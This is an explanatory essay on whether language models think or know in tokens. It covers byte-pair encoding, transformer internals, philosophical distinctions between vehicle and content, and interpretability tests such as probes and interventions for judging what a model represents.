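# Whether language models think or know in tokens

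## How language models use tokens

A language model is a program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each way the text could continue. The large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude work on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts incoming text into tokens, and the model writes its replies one token at a time. A token is often a whole English word together with the space before it, but it may also be a fragment of a word, a comma or a single byte.

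People often say that a language model "thinks in tokens" or, of a particular piece of text, that the model "knows this token is French". Either claim might be true on some reading, but neither follows from the fact that models use tokens. A telegraph clerk receives and sends everything in Morse code, but that doesn't show that the clerk thinks in dots and dashes. Similarly, a model's inputs and outputs are tokens, but finding out what it computes with in between requires studying the model itself. A token can also be French without anything inside the model representing that it is.

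### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, gives two reasons for not simply using words as tokens. First, some languages, such as Chinese and Thai, don't put spaces between words, so it is unclear where one word ends and the next begins. For example, a Chinese sentence meaning "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words by one standard and five by another. Second, new words keep appearing however much text one collects, so no list of words is ever complete. Using single characters avoids both problems but produces long sequences. Most current tokenizers compromise between words and characters, usually through byte-pair encoding (BPE). Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, the manual for a popular library for running open models, lists Llama, Gemma and Qwen2 among the model families that use BPE.

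BPE began in 1994 as a method for compressing data. *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (Sennrich, Haddow and Birch, 2015) adapted it to translation systems, which then typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 words and used a dictionary to translate other words. The procedure starts from single characters. It counts every pair of neighbouring pieces inside the words of a training corpus, merges the most frequent pair into a new piece, and repeats. The user chooses only the number of merges. The final vocabulary contains the initial characters plus one new piece for each merge.

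*Byte-Pair Encoding tokenization*, a page of Hugging Face's online course, illustrates this with a toy corpus that contains *hug* 10 times, *pug* 5 times, *pun* 12 times, *bun* 4 times and *hugs* 5 times. Three merges go as follows.

| Merge | Most frequent pair | Count | The five words afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | | h·u·g, p·u·g, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·u·g·s |
| 1 | u + g | 20 | h·ug, p·ug, p·u·n, b·u·n, h·ug·s |
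| 2 | u + n | 16 | h·ug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, h·ug·s |
| 3 | h + ug | 15 | hug, p·ug, p·un, b·un, hug·s |

The count of 20 for *u* + *g* comes from *hug* (10), *pug* (5) and *hugs* (5). The next most frequent pair at the start is *p* + *u*, with 17. But each merge changes the counts for the next. After the first merge joins the *u* and *g* in *pug*, *p* + *u* has only the 12 occurrences in *pun*, and *u* + *n* overtakes it.

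To split a new word, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the learned merges in the order it learned them. The word *bug*, which is not in the corpus, becomes *b* + *ug*. The algorithm only counts how often symbols appear next to each other and has no access to meaning. It splits *unhug* into *un* + *hug*, which matches the English prefix, but the same merges would split *thug* into *t* + *hug* if the starting alphabet had included the letter *t*.

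Real tokenizers differ from the toy mostly in scale. Many start from the 256 bytes instead of letters, as the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-2 does, so that no character is unknown. They then run tens of thousands of merges over a large corpus and end with 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Since English dominates the corpus, the merges mostly build English words. Jurafsky and Martin give a 16-word Spanish recipe sentence that takes 33 tokens, with *hondo* ("deep") split into *h* and *ondo*. Its 14-word English translation takes 18 tokens, with no word split. In the newest draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens for the 12 German words in the title of one of Einstein's papers. If a model did think in tokens, its units would therefore be close to words in English but fragments of words in German.

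### One text, many tokenizations

The three merges leave a vocabulary of ten pieces: the seven letters *b, g, h, n, p, s, u*, plus *ug*, *un* and *hug*. These pieces can form *hugs* in three ways, as h·u·g·s, h·ug·s or hug·s. All three decode to the same text, but the tokenizer only ever produces hug·s, because it applies its merges in a fixed order. Researchers call the tokenizer's own split the canonical tokenization. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026) defines this formally, using T(x) for the set of all token sequences that decode to the text x. The canonical tokenization is the one member of T(x) that the tokenizer returns, and every other member is non-canonical, with the split into single characters as the extreme case.

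T(x) grows exponentially with the length of the text, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. A ten-word text whose words can each be split in three ways has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, tokenizations. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) gives an example in which "Hello, world" has 78.

This has an odd consequence for what it means to ask how probable a text is. A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens. Nothing in its design stops it from writing *hugs* as h·ug·s, and the reader of the output would never notice. Strictly, then, the probability of a text is a sum over everything that decodes to it:

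P(x) = sum of P(t) over all t in T(x)

In practice, the canonical tokenization accounts for nearly all of the sum, as it does for "Hello, world". *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenization was the most likely one and that its probability was very close to that of the text as a whole, though its experiments left out the larger models. One would expect this of models trained on canonically tokenized text. Experimenters can also use non-canonical tokenizations, which change the tokens but not the text, to test how much a model depends on the particular tokens it receives. The results bear on what models know about spelling.

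### From token to prediction

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a neural-network design from 2017. Jurafsky and Martin give the example text "So long and thanks for", and we can follow its last token, *for*, through such a model.

The tokenizer replaces *for* with a number, its position in the vocabulary. The model has a table, called the embedding matrix, with one row for each vocabulary entry, and it uses the number to look up the token's row. That row is the token's embedding, a vector of d numbers learned during training. In the original transformer, d was 512.

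The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a vector that the model keeps at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. Models usually have 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin. Each layer makes two additions. First, attention compares the vector at the current position with the vectors at earlier positions, gives each a weight, and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. Only attention carries information from one position to another. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", attention can add information from *chicken* to the vector at *it*. Next, a small feedforward network, also known as a multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting value (a "neuron") through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix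 to get back to d numbers, which it adds to the stream.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two additions as equations. Apart from a rescaling step and some notation, for the vector x at position i they come to this:

x_mid = x_old + Attention(vectors at positions 1 to i)

x_new = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at *for* by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each vocabulary entry. This gives every entry a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. In the textbook's illustration, *all* gets 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input and runs the model again. Each run through all the layers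 is called a forward pass.

The vector at *for* begins as a table row that depends only on *for*, and it ends as a vector from which the model can predict *all*. The model's design determines this start and end but not what the vector holds halfway through, which researchers can learn only by examining the vector.

Training fixes the values in all these matrices. The model receives real text and, at every position, assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. Its error there, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability:

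loss = −log P(next token | all tokens so far)

If the text continues with *all*, a probability of 0.44 gives a loss of about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with *that*, the loss is about 2.53. An optimisation procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The formula has no term for spelling, meaning or language. The model learns about these only as far as they help with prediction, though they may help a great deal. Jurafsky and Martin point out that continuing "The square root of 4 is" requires some arithmetic, and that to continue "With roses, dahlias, and peonies, I was surrounded by" it helps to know that these are flowers.

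### The number is only a label

In an example from *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), " at" has the number 379 and " the" has 262. The model uses these numbers only to look up rows of its embedding matrix, never as quantities. A BPE tokenizer commonly numbers its entries in the order it made them, so a low number may hint that a piece is common. But if someone shuffled all the numbers in the vocabulary and rearranged the rows of the embedding matrix and the columns of the unembedding matrix to match, the model would compute exactly what it computed before.

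The model's input therefore contains no letters. Jurafsky and Martin observe that the tokenizer of OpenAI's GPT-4o treats *anyhow* after a space as one token, but splits *Anyhow* at the start of a sentence into *Any* and *how*. A human reader sees nearly the same string both times, but the model receives one number for the first and two unrelated numbers for the second. Numerals are also split inconsistently. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer*, 127 is one token while 677 is two. A token's number doesn't indicate its language either. Any information a model has about a token's spelling, meaning or language is stored in its weights, which are set during training.

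### Types and occurrences

Philosophers used the word "token" first, and they use it differently. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce introduced the distinction between types and tokens in 1906, according to Liebesman's *Types and Tokens*, an entry in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*. Peirce remarked that a printed page has about twenty *the*s on it, yet in another sense English has only one word "the". The one word is a type, and the twenty inscriptions on the page are its tokens.

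In that usage, an entry in a model's vocabulary is a type, and only its occurrences in particular texts are tokens. Engineers use "token" for both. Jurafsky and Martin use the word only for the output of tokenizers, and say "instances" for what older linguistics called word tokens. Where the difference matters, the terms "vocabulary entry" and "occurrence" distinguish the two.

Whether "token" means a vocabulary entry or an occurrence does matter for the claim "this token is French." The string *pain* is an English word for suffering and the French word for bread. If a vocabulary has one entry for it, that entry is no more French than English, but an occurrence on the price list of a Paris bakery is plainly French. Other properties belong only to the entry. Liebesman's example is being the most commonly used word in English, which is true of "the" but not of any single inscription of it.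 The same distinction applies inside the model. An embedding belongs to a vocabulary entry and is identical in every text, while the residual stream after the first layer belongs to an occurrence, because attention has mixed in the context. Someone who claims to have found Frenchness in a model should say whether they found it in the embedding or the residual stream.

### Four tools for looking inside

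Most of the evidence about what happens between embedding and unembedding comes from four methods. Further argument is needed to establish what a success with any of them proves about knowledge.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, separately from the model, to predict some property of the text from one of the model's internal vectors. The property might be a word's part of speech, or whether a sentence is favourable or hostile. The probe's accuracy on examples outside its training data measures how much information about the property one can recover from the vector.

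Activation patching measures the causal effect of an internal vector on a model's prediction by copying the vector from one run into another and comparing the outputs before and after. Ferrando and colleagues illustrate it with the prompts "Paris is in" and "Rome is in". Copying the output of one MLP from the Paris run into the Rome run flips the prediction from Italy to France.

The logit lens takes a residual stream vector from a middle layer and applies the unembedding to it directly, skipping the remaining layers. This ranks the whole vocabulary by how strongly the vector would favour each token if the model produced its output at that point.

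A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to rebuild a model's internal vectors from learned directions, usually called features. It has a large stock of features, but only a few may be active at a time. For any vector, it measures which features are active and how strongly. Researchers then name a feature, for example "French text", by reading the passages on which it is most active.

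## What it could mean to think in tokens

Suppose a user sends a language model the sentence "She ordered a croissant." and the tokenizer splits it into six tokens: *She*, *ordered*, *a*, *cro*, *issant* and the full stop. Someone who says the model thinks about this sentence in tokens could mean any of four things.

| Claim | What it asserts | Applied to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Interface claim | Text enters and leaves the model as tokens | The model receives six vocabulary numbers and replies with more of them |
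| Internal-unit claim | The states the model computes with correspond one to one to tokens | One state stands for *cro* and another for *issant*, with no single state for the pastry |
| Step claim | Each output token marks one unit of computation or thought | A ten-token reply takes ten steps of thought |
| Content claim | The model represents facts about tokens themselves | The model has the information that *cro* has three letters |

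The interface claim is true of language models by design. The weakest reading of the step claim is too, because a model runs one forward pass for each token it writes. The stronger reading, that each pass completes one piece of thinking, is controversial because a model might instead determine its whole reply in the first pass and use the later ones only to write it out.

None of the four claims implies any of the others. Imagine four systems that deal with the croissant sentence, with exactly one claim true of each. A model first merges the six tokens into a single vector that stands for a woman ordering a pastry, works out its complete reply from that vector, and only then converts the reply into tokens. Only the interface claim is true of this model. A robot waiter hears the sentence and fetches a croissant, so no text enters or leaves it. But its engineers gave it one internal state for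 each entry in a tokenizer's vocabulary, and it computes with those states, so the internal-unit claim is true of it. A translation program receives a photograph of the printed sentence, computes with patches of the image, and draws exactly one inference for each token it writes, so the step claim is true of it. A person who has studied the tokenizer's vocabulary knows that *cro* has three letters. The content claim is true of this person, who reads letters, answers aloud and doesn't think in tokens. It is false of the three machines, which have no information about how tokens are spelled.

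Transformers keep one residual stream vector at every token position, so six tokens give six vectors at every layer. But the internal-unit claim is about what those vectors represent. Zimmerman, Hudon and colleagues (2024), in *Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer*, point out that attention adds information about the context, so a vector soon stops representing its own token alone. The vector at *issant* might come to represent the whole pastry, while later layers ignore the one at *cro*. The internal-unit claim would then be false, even though each token would still have its own vector.

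### Vehicle and content

Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation from its content. Egan's *How to think about mental content* describes the vehicle as a physical state or structure that has causal powers and produces behaviour. The content is what that state means. When someone prints the croissant sentence, the vehicle is ink and the content is that a woman ordered a croissant. The ink is black, but its colour isn't part of the content.

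People sometimes assume that a thought has the properties of whatever carries it. Millikan (1991), in *Perceptual Content and Fregean Myth*, recalls that her small daughter once woke up in Millikan's bed and announced, "Mommy, I saw your dream!" The girl took the dream to be her mother's because it had happened in her mother's bed. Millikan thinks philosophers make subtler versions of the same mistake. She cites Kant's suggestion that Hume confused a succession of representations with a representation of succession. Thinking of lightning and then of thunder is a succession of thoughts, but thinking that the thunder came *after* the lightning requires a thought about their order.

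The sentence "Dinner followed the concert" mentions dinner first but represents the concert as coming first. Dennett and Kinsbourne argued in 1992 that, similarly, the order in which brain events occur doesn't determine the order in which a person experiences the things those events represent.

Hurley (1998), in *Vehicles, Contents, Conceptual Structure, and Externalism*, gives the general rule that one shouldn't assume a vehicle's properties appear in what it represents, or that the represented properties belong to the vehicle. Hurley connects this with the difference between a person, who has thoughts, and the subpersonal events that carry them. It is doubtful that a language model has anything like a personal level, but the rule doesn't depend on its having one.

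The rule blocks two inferences about tokens. Even if a model's thoughts came in token-sized pieces, that wouldn't make them about tokens, just as writing a sentence about croissants in English doesn't make it about English. And a model's representation that *croissant* is a French word need not itself be French, or have two parts because the word has two tokens. The internal-unit claim (about vehicles) and the content claim (about contents) therefore need separate evidence.

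### From the interface to the thought

The usual reasoning behind "it thinks in tokens" goes roughly as follows:

1. A language model receives and emits only tokens.
2. Whatever receives and emits only units of one kind computes in those units.
3. So a language model computes, or thinks, in tokens.

The argument is valid, and the first premise is true of models that handle only text. The second premise is about every possible system, so one counterexample refutes it.

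The telegraph clerk is such a counterexample. When he receives ···· · ·−·· ·−−·, Morse code for HELP, he wonders who is in trouble and where the nearest doctor lives, and he would wonder the same if the message had come in a different code. But a clerk who relays messages in a language he can't read copies them letter by letter, so letters are the units of his work. Both clerks have the same interface, so the interface can't determine the units.

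A telegraph clerk learned about doctors away from the telegraph, and so doesn't receive *only* Morse, but a chess program can exchange nothing with the world except moves written as text. When it receives "Nf3", meaning that a knight moves to f3, the text doesn't include the square the knight came from. The program works this out from its record of the position, which many programs keep as a set of 64-bit numbers with one bit for each square of the board. It clears the bit for g1, where the knight was, sets the bit for f3, and searches through possible replies. The program therefore computes with a representation of the board, even though its input and output are only moves.

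Programmers gave the chess program its board, whereas a language model has had only tokens to learn from. This difference doesn't establish the second premise, because training rewards any internal state that improves the prediction of the next token, whatever that state corresponds to. Training can therefore favour states that track people, places or chess positions if tracking them improves prediction. Finding out whether it actually produces such states requires examining trained models, which the second premise was supposed to make unnecessary.

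Some machines do compute in the units they exchange. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined one, now known as Blockhead, that holds intelligent conversations by looking up the user's words in a database of all possible exchanges. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) note that language models aren't literally Blockheads, since they produce text that wasn't in their training data and can memorise only a limited amount. But a program can write new text and still compute in tokens. For example, a table that records how often each token follows each pair of tokens has the same interface as a transformer and can generate new text from those counts alone.

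A related argument holds that because models learn by predicting tokens, predicting tokens is all they do. Millière and Buckner call this the redescription fallacy. The argument leaves out the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot and optimises for other goals, such as helpfulness. A training objective also does not fully describe what the resulting system does.

Zimmerman and colleagues have a better argument, because it concerns what happens between input and output. They point out that tokens determine much of a transformer's design, including how attention works, how information passes between layers, and how much computation the model does, since it runs one forward pass for each token it generates. The telegraph clerk is not a counterexample, because nothing makes the clerk spend a fixed amount of thought on each dot. But these facts show only how a model schedules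 its computation and how many vectors it keeps, not what the vectors represent.

### Why the encoding still matters

Even if tokens are only an encoding, they can affect how a model thinks, because two encodings can carry the same information but differ greatly in how much work it takes to use it. XLVII and 47 represent the same number, but multiplying XLVII by XIX on paper is much harder than multiplying 47 by 19.

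Suppose a user asks how many times the letter *s* occurs in *croissant*. If the model receives only the vocabulary numbers of *cro* and *issant*, it must already have learned how *issant* is spelled, because it can't find the two *s*'s in its input as it could if it received letters.

Tokens reduce the computation needed for other work. The croissant sentence has 24 characters, counting spaces, but only six tokens. If attention compares each position with itself and every earlier position, it makes 300 comparisons for characters and 21 for tokens. The word *ordered* is also a single token, so the model can look up a vector for it instead of assembling one from seven letters.

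Zimmerman and colleagues give the example of 9,342, which a tokenizer could split into 9, a comma and 342, or into 9, a comma, 3 and 42. A person adding a column of figures starts with the last digit, 2. The model's last token is 342 in one case and 42 in the other, and the vocabulary numbers for these tokens don't indicate that both tokens end in 2.

An encoding's usefulness also depends on the operations available to the system that receives it. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that attention is powerful because it computes relations between vectors, which lets the model use information that is only implicit in the distances between them. Recurrent networks, an older design, compress the preceding text into a single vector that they update with each token, and they have no operation for comparing embeddings with one another. Two models could therefore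 receive identical tokens but differ in which facts they can easily use.

Zimmerman and colleagues argue that tokenization shapes what models think, not just how fast they run. They describe tokens as the "eye" of a language model and as its semantic primitives, the pieces from which it builds meanings. To see what a model stores under a single token, they used RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer model that fills in missing words and, unlike the models behind chatbots, uses the text on both sides of the gap. They gave it passages of English fiction that contained a chosen token, recorded the vector at that token after every layer, and compressed the results into a two-dimensional map. On the map for *bank*, financial banks were separate from river banks, and bank buildings were separate from banks as institutions. The map for *run* had clusters for "rung" and "runnels", because the tokenizer had split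 *run* off from the rest of both words. "Rung" therefore starts from the same vector as "run", although the two words are related only by spelling.

This shows that a tokenizer can leave a model with extra work. It is much weaker evidence that the tokenizer limits what the model can represent, since the separate clusters suggest that RoBERTa did that work successfully. Zimmerman and colleagues also interpreted the clusters by eye, warned that their method can produce finer clusters than the data contain, and didn't compare models that differed only in their tokenizers.

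In their most striking example, ChatGPT explained the archaic word "besperple", which means something like "bespatter", as the prefix *bes* followed by *perple*. The actual prefix is *be-*, but the tokenizer appears to split the word after *bes*. If that caused the mistake, a property of the vehicle has affected the content of the answer. Hurley's rule allows for this but doesn't let us assume it, and one conversation, which Zimmerman and colleagues call anecdotal, isn't enough to establish it.

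They also call tokens a form of "instantiated linguistic relativism", after the theory that the language people speak influences how they think. But they concede that models may build abstractions on top of tokens and so may not be overly constrained by them in practice. On that version of their view, tokens influence what a model learns easily, but the internal-unit claim may still be false.

### Sentences and concepts as units

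Some researchers think that models should work with units larger than tokens. In *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025) argue that ordinary transformers tie their internal states too closely to word order and often fail to form a consistent picture of the situation a text describes. One symptom is the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" often fails to infer "B is A". People, by contrast, remember the events they read about but soon forget the exact words.

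One alternative, the Thought Gestalt model, writes one sentence at a time. It compresses each finished sentence into a single vector and uses up to 40 of these vectors when writing the next. It still learns only by predicting tokens. Another system, the Large Concept Model, predicts a vector for the entire next sentence and then decodes that vector into tokens. Both systems still output text as tokens, so their designers are disputing only the units a model uses internally.

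Borazjanizadeh and McClelland compared their model with GPT-2 models of the same size, about 85 million parameters. After training on 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text, their model had a perplexity of 23.2 and GPT-2 had 24.0. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They estimate that GPT-2 would need 5 to 8% more data to match their model. The advantage shrank when they replaced sentences with chunks of a fixed number of tokens, which suggests that units of meaning help more than longer units alone. However, these models are very small and the gain is modest.

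The gain also doesn't show that ordinary transformers think in tokens. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland take their sentence vector from the seventh layer because earlier research found that the middle layers of transformers hold the most contextual information, while the top layers specialise in choosing the next token. That finding suggests that ordinary transformers already form states broader than a token, even if less efficiently than a model built to do so.

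Bau Lab's *Are Concepts Different from Words?*, the opening notes of a course on the inner workings of language models, defends a stronger version of this idea. The notes treat concepts as invariants, internal structures whose role stays the same when someone translates or rephrases a text and the words change. One of their examples is the function vector. Researchers extract this vector from a model while it performs a task, such as answering with antonyms, and insert it into another context, where it can make the model perform the same task. Countless token sequences could set up the antonym task, so the vector doesn't correspond to any particular one.

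If the Bau Lab is right, the internal-unit claim does not hold for everything a model computes with, though some states, perhaps in the first and last layers, could still correspond closely to tokens. Mallory argues against looking for a single vehicle or format of representation in a transformer. Some representations may be labels, as with some methods of tokenization, while others may be directions in a space of vectors or distances between vectors. In that case, the question of what a model thinks in has more than one correct answer, even for one model reading one sentence.

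### Tokens and the language of thought

In 1975 the American philosopher Jerry Fodor proposed a well-known theory that people think in an internal language of thought, and that thinking literally consists of operations on its symbols. *From Word Models to World Models* (2023) describes this language as a structured set of symbols for conceptual knowledge, in which people compose and run mental programs. Fodor's hypothesis is meant to explain why certain abilities come together. Millière and Buckner give the example that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". We would expect this if the two thoughts have the same parts and differ only in their arrangement.

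Tokens resemble the symbols of a language of thought in that they are discrete, come from a finite list and recur in endless combinations. Such a language also needs each symbol to contribute its meaning wherever it occurs, and a syntax that determines what a combination of symbols means. Thinking must consist of operations that respect this syntax.

Many tokens add no meaning to the words they form. Neither *cro* nor *issant* means anything on its own, and *run* adds nothing to the meaning of "rung". Most English words also have no token of their own. When Zimmerman and colleagues checked a list of 189,558 words, some very rare, against the vocabularies of 38 models, about two thirds were in none of them. They also discuss an experimental "lexinvariant" model that has no fixed table of embeddings, so its tokens carry no stored meaning from one text to the next. It still performs somewhat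 comparably to an ordinary model, which would be surprising if models had to use tokens as symbols with constant meanings.

A string of tokens also has too little structure to be a thought. The phrase "old men and women" can mean old men and old women, or old men and women of any age. The tokens are the same on both readings, so if the tokens were the thought, both readings would be the same thought. Conversely, *hugs* would be a different thought when split as hug·s than when split as h·ug·s, although the word is the same. One could reply that the real symbols are the vectors that the model computes from the tokens in context. This may be right, but those vectors don't come from a fixed list of text pieces, so accepting the reply means giving up the idea that the model's language of thought consists of tokens.

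A transformer might still have a language of thought made of something other than tokens. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that neural networks either fail to explain abilities like the one with Jerry and Paul or explain them by implementing a conventional symbol system. According to Millière and Buckner, the evidence from current models is mixed. On artificial test languages, standard transformers recombine known words in familiar structures almost perfectly, but in one set of experiments they failed almost completely when the structures were new. Later researchers attributed part of the failure to quirks in how the answers were written out in the tests.

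Researchers have also found something like symbolic operations inside language models. On some tasks, models add an abstract vector, a "binding ID", to their representations of a thing and its attribute to mark that the two belong together. Given "Anna has the key and Ben has the map", a model could use one ID to link Anna with the key and another to link Ben with the map. Millière and Buckner say it is still debated whether such mechanisms amount to a language of thought in Fodor's sense. If they do, some of that language's most important symbols are missing from the tokenizer's vocabulary, because a binding ID is a vector the model learned to use during training and doesn't stand for any piece of text.

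## What it takes to know something about a token

The content claim is that a language model represents facts about tokens themselves, such as the fact that a certain token is French. A system can treat French tokens differently from English ones without representing their language at all, so different treatment doesn't show that a model knows the tokens are French, though people often argue that it does. The difference in treatment is easy to confirm, since almost any chatbot will continue a French sentence in French.

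A program that writes text by looking up each pair of tokens in a table of counts might follow "du pain" ("some bread") with *frais* ("fresh") and "the pain" with *relief*. Its behaviour differs between the two languages, but nothing in the table stands for French. Deleting the row for "du pain" would not change how the program continues any other French phrase.

The model may also treat French tokens differently because of some other property they tend to have. For example, tokenizers built mostly from English text split French words into more fragments than English words. A model that gave less weight to fragments would treat French differently on average, but it would treat rare English surnames the same way as French, because they are also split into fragments.

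A state can carry information about language without being knowledge. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, although the snow knows nothing about animals.

### Three conditions for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks what else a state needs in order to count as a representation. She considers the vectors that a model produces at one place, such as one layer and position, across all the inputs of a task. These vectors represent a property of the inputs if they meet three conditions:

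1. Information: the vectors bear information about the property.
2. Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
3. Misrepresentation: a vector can, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

Harding takes the conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science and offers them as building blocks for a theory, not as a strict definition. She measures information as the amount by which the vector h reduces uncertainty about the property Z:

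I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

Suppose half the words in a collection of texts are French. Before anyone looks at a word's vector, the uncertainty about whether the word is French is one bit. If a probe's average loss on new examples is 0.2 bits, at most 0.2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the vectors carry at least 0.8 bits of information about whether a word is French.

Use helps explain a model's successes, and Misrepresentation helps explain its failures. In one of Harding's examples, the older model BERT classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has mistaken the noun *waltzes* for a verb. This explanation makes sense only if some state inside BERT represents parts of speech and can get them wrong.

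Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, draw on Harding for the link between probes and information but set their own five conditions. Two of these, that a model's states carry information about the world and that they cause its behaviour, roughly match Information and Use. The other three are that the model reasons with these states in familiar ways, that the states mirror the structure of what they represent, and that a selective process such as training produced them. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet all five, but they leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires.

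### A ladder of tests

Harding's conditions suggest a series of tests, each stricter than the last. The table applies them to an invented model that reads English and French. Its vocabulary has a single entry for *pain*, so only the context shows which language the word is in.

| Test | What researchers look for | Invented result for *pain* |
|---|---|---|
| Variation | Behaviour varies with the property | The model continues "Elle achète du pain" ("She is buying bread") in French and "She felt a sharp pain" in English |
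| Reading | A probe can read the property from an internal vector | A probe tells the French occurrence from the English one |
| Intervention | Changing the vector changes behaviour as predicted | Moving the vector from "French" towards "English" makes English continuations more likely |
| Error | A wrong vector produces the matching mistake | In an English story set in a Paris bakery, the vector is wrongly "French" and the model takes the baker's pain for bread |
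| Range | The same information serves several tasks, including report | The same change to the vector alters the model's translation, its spelling corrections and its answer to "Which language is that word?" |

The table of token counts passes the variation test, but the other tests can't be applied to it because it has no internal vectors. A model could pass the reading test but fail the intervention test if its vectors contained information about language that its later layers did not use. Researchers have run several of these tests on real models, for both language and spelling, and a positive result is stronger evidence with some tools than with others.

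### What a probe can show

A model's vectors preserve most of the information in its input, so a sufficiently powerful probe can compute almost anything that follows from that input. For example, the vector at *chien* ("dog") usually identifies the token, so a probe that had memorised a list of French words could label it as French even if the model had no information about which words were French.

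Goldstein and Levinstein describe the same problem in Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Nobody gave it the rules or showed it a board. Yet probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's vectors, with an error rate of only 1.7%. The model might track the board, or its vectors might record only the moves, and a powerful probe might have learned the rules and computed the board from those moves.

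In 2019 Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks as a safeguard against probes that memorise. The experimenter gives each word an arbitrary label that stays the same wherever the word appears, so *chien* might count as "French" and *fromage* ("cheese") as "English". Because the labels follow no pattern, a probe can learn them only by memorising words one at a time. If a certain kind of probe does this well, its success with the real labels may be memorisation too. Harding explains the safeguard as a way of choosing probes that could plausibly stand in for the model's later layers, on the assumption that those layers don't read a property by memorising examples. Researchers often choose small linear probes for a similar reason, though which probes make good stand-ins is still an open question.

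Control tasks don't rule out the possibility that a probe is detecting a correlated property. If most of the French examples come from restaurant reviews, the probe may detect food instead of French. Testing it on French articles about London and English articles about Paris cooking would help separate language from topic. A probe that passes every such check shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the model uses it.

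### What an intervention can show

To test whether a model uses the information in a vector, researchers change the vector and observe the effect on the output. In Harding's ideal experiment, the change reduces the information about one property and leaves information about all other properties roughly unchanged. Suppose probes give *pain* a 95% probability of being French. After the change, that probability should fall, perhaps to 50%, while probes for whether the word is a noun, or singular, should give the same results as before.

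The output must also get worse in the expected way. Harding discusses a model that predicts the verb after "the man with the children". Before the intervention, it gives *is* 99% and *are* 1%. If removing information about grammatical number brings both to 50%, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives *was* 99% and *were* 1%, the output has changed but the model still distinguishes singular from plural. Similarly, removing the information that *pain* is French should make the invented model split its probability between French and English continuations. If it produces gibberish, the experiment has probably damaged something else.

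Activation patching takes the replacement vector from another run of the model, so the vector is one the model produces. But the texts used in the two runs should differ only in the property under test, and it is hard to find a French and an English use of *pain* that don't also differ in meaning. The experimenter must also assume that the model represented the other text correctly.

Other methods edit the vector directly and can push the model into states it never enters when reading ordinary text. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that this happens with a wide range of methods. Some experiments multiply the strength of a feature by as much as 15. An unusual state may be harmless, but it may also produce the predicted output by a route the model doesn't normally use, in which case the experiment doesn't show how the model normally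 produces that output.

Makelov and colleagues showed that an intervention can succeed in this way, through a normally dormant pathway. Wu and colleagues disputed how common the problem is in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) tests methods for detecting it by giving a pretrained model extra pathways that have no effect on the benchmark prompts, so researchers know in advance which interventions are misleading.

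A failed intervention is also ambiguous. Later layers may have backup mechanisms that restore the output, or the model may use the information in a form that the experimenter didn't remove. One method repeatedly trains a linear probe to detect a property and removes the part of the vector that the probe relies on, until linear probes can no longer detect it. Harding notes that a non-linear probe could still recover the property afterwards.

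Evidence is strongest when several methods agree and an intervention changes the model's behaviour in a specific way. Changing the vectors that seem to encode the board in Othello-GPT can change the moves it predicts, which makes it less likely that the board existed only in the probe. Li and colleagues also retrained the model without a quarter of the game tree. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) reports that it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on ordinary games, which would be hard to explain if it had only memorised sequences.

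### Errors and range

The error test looks for a mistake that matches a wrong state. In the invented bakery story, the model reads the baker's *pain* as bread. If researchers correct the vector at *pain* and the mistake disappears, misrepresentation explains the mistake well. A model with no information about language could make the same mistake, but it would have no vector for them to correct.

Yetman rejects Misrepresentation as a criterion. If a map of Toronto is right only about the highways, a driver who uses only highways will do as well with it as with a perfect map. And a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round can fail constantly. Errors of representation and errors of behaviour can therefore occur separately. But a behavioural error that matches a representational one is still useful evidence, because it helps to distinguish a state that represents French from one that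 represents, say, rare fragments.

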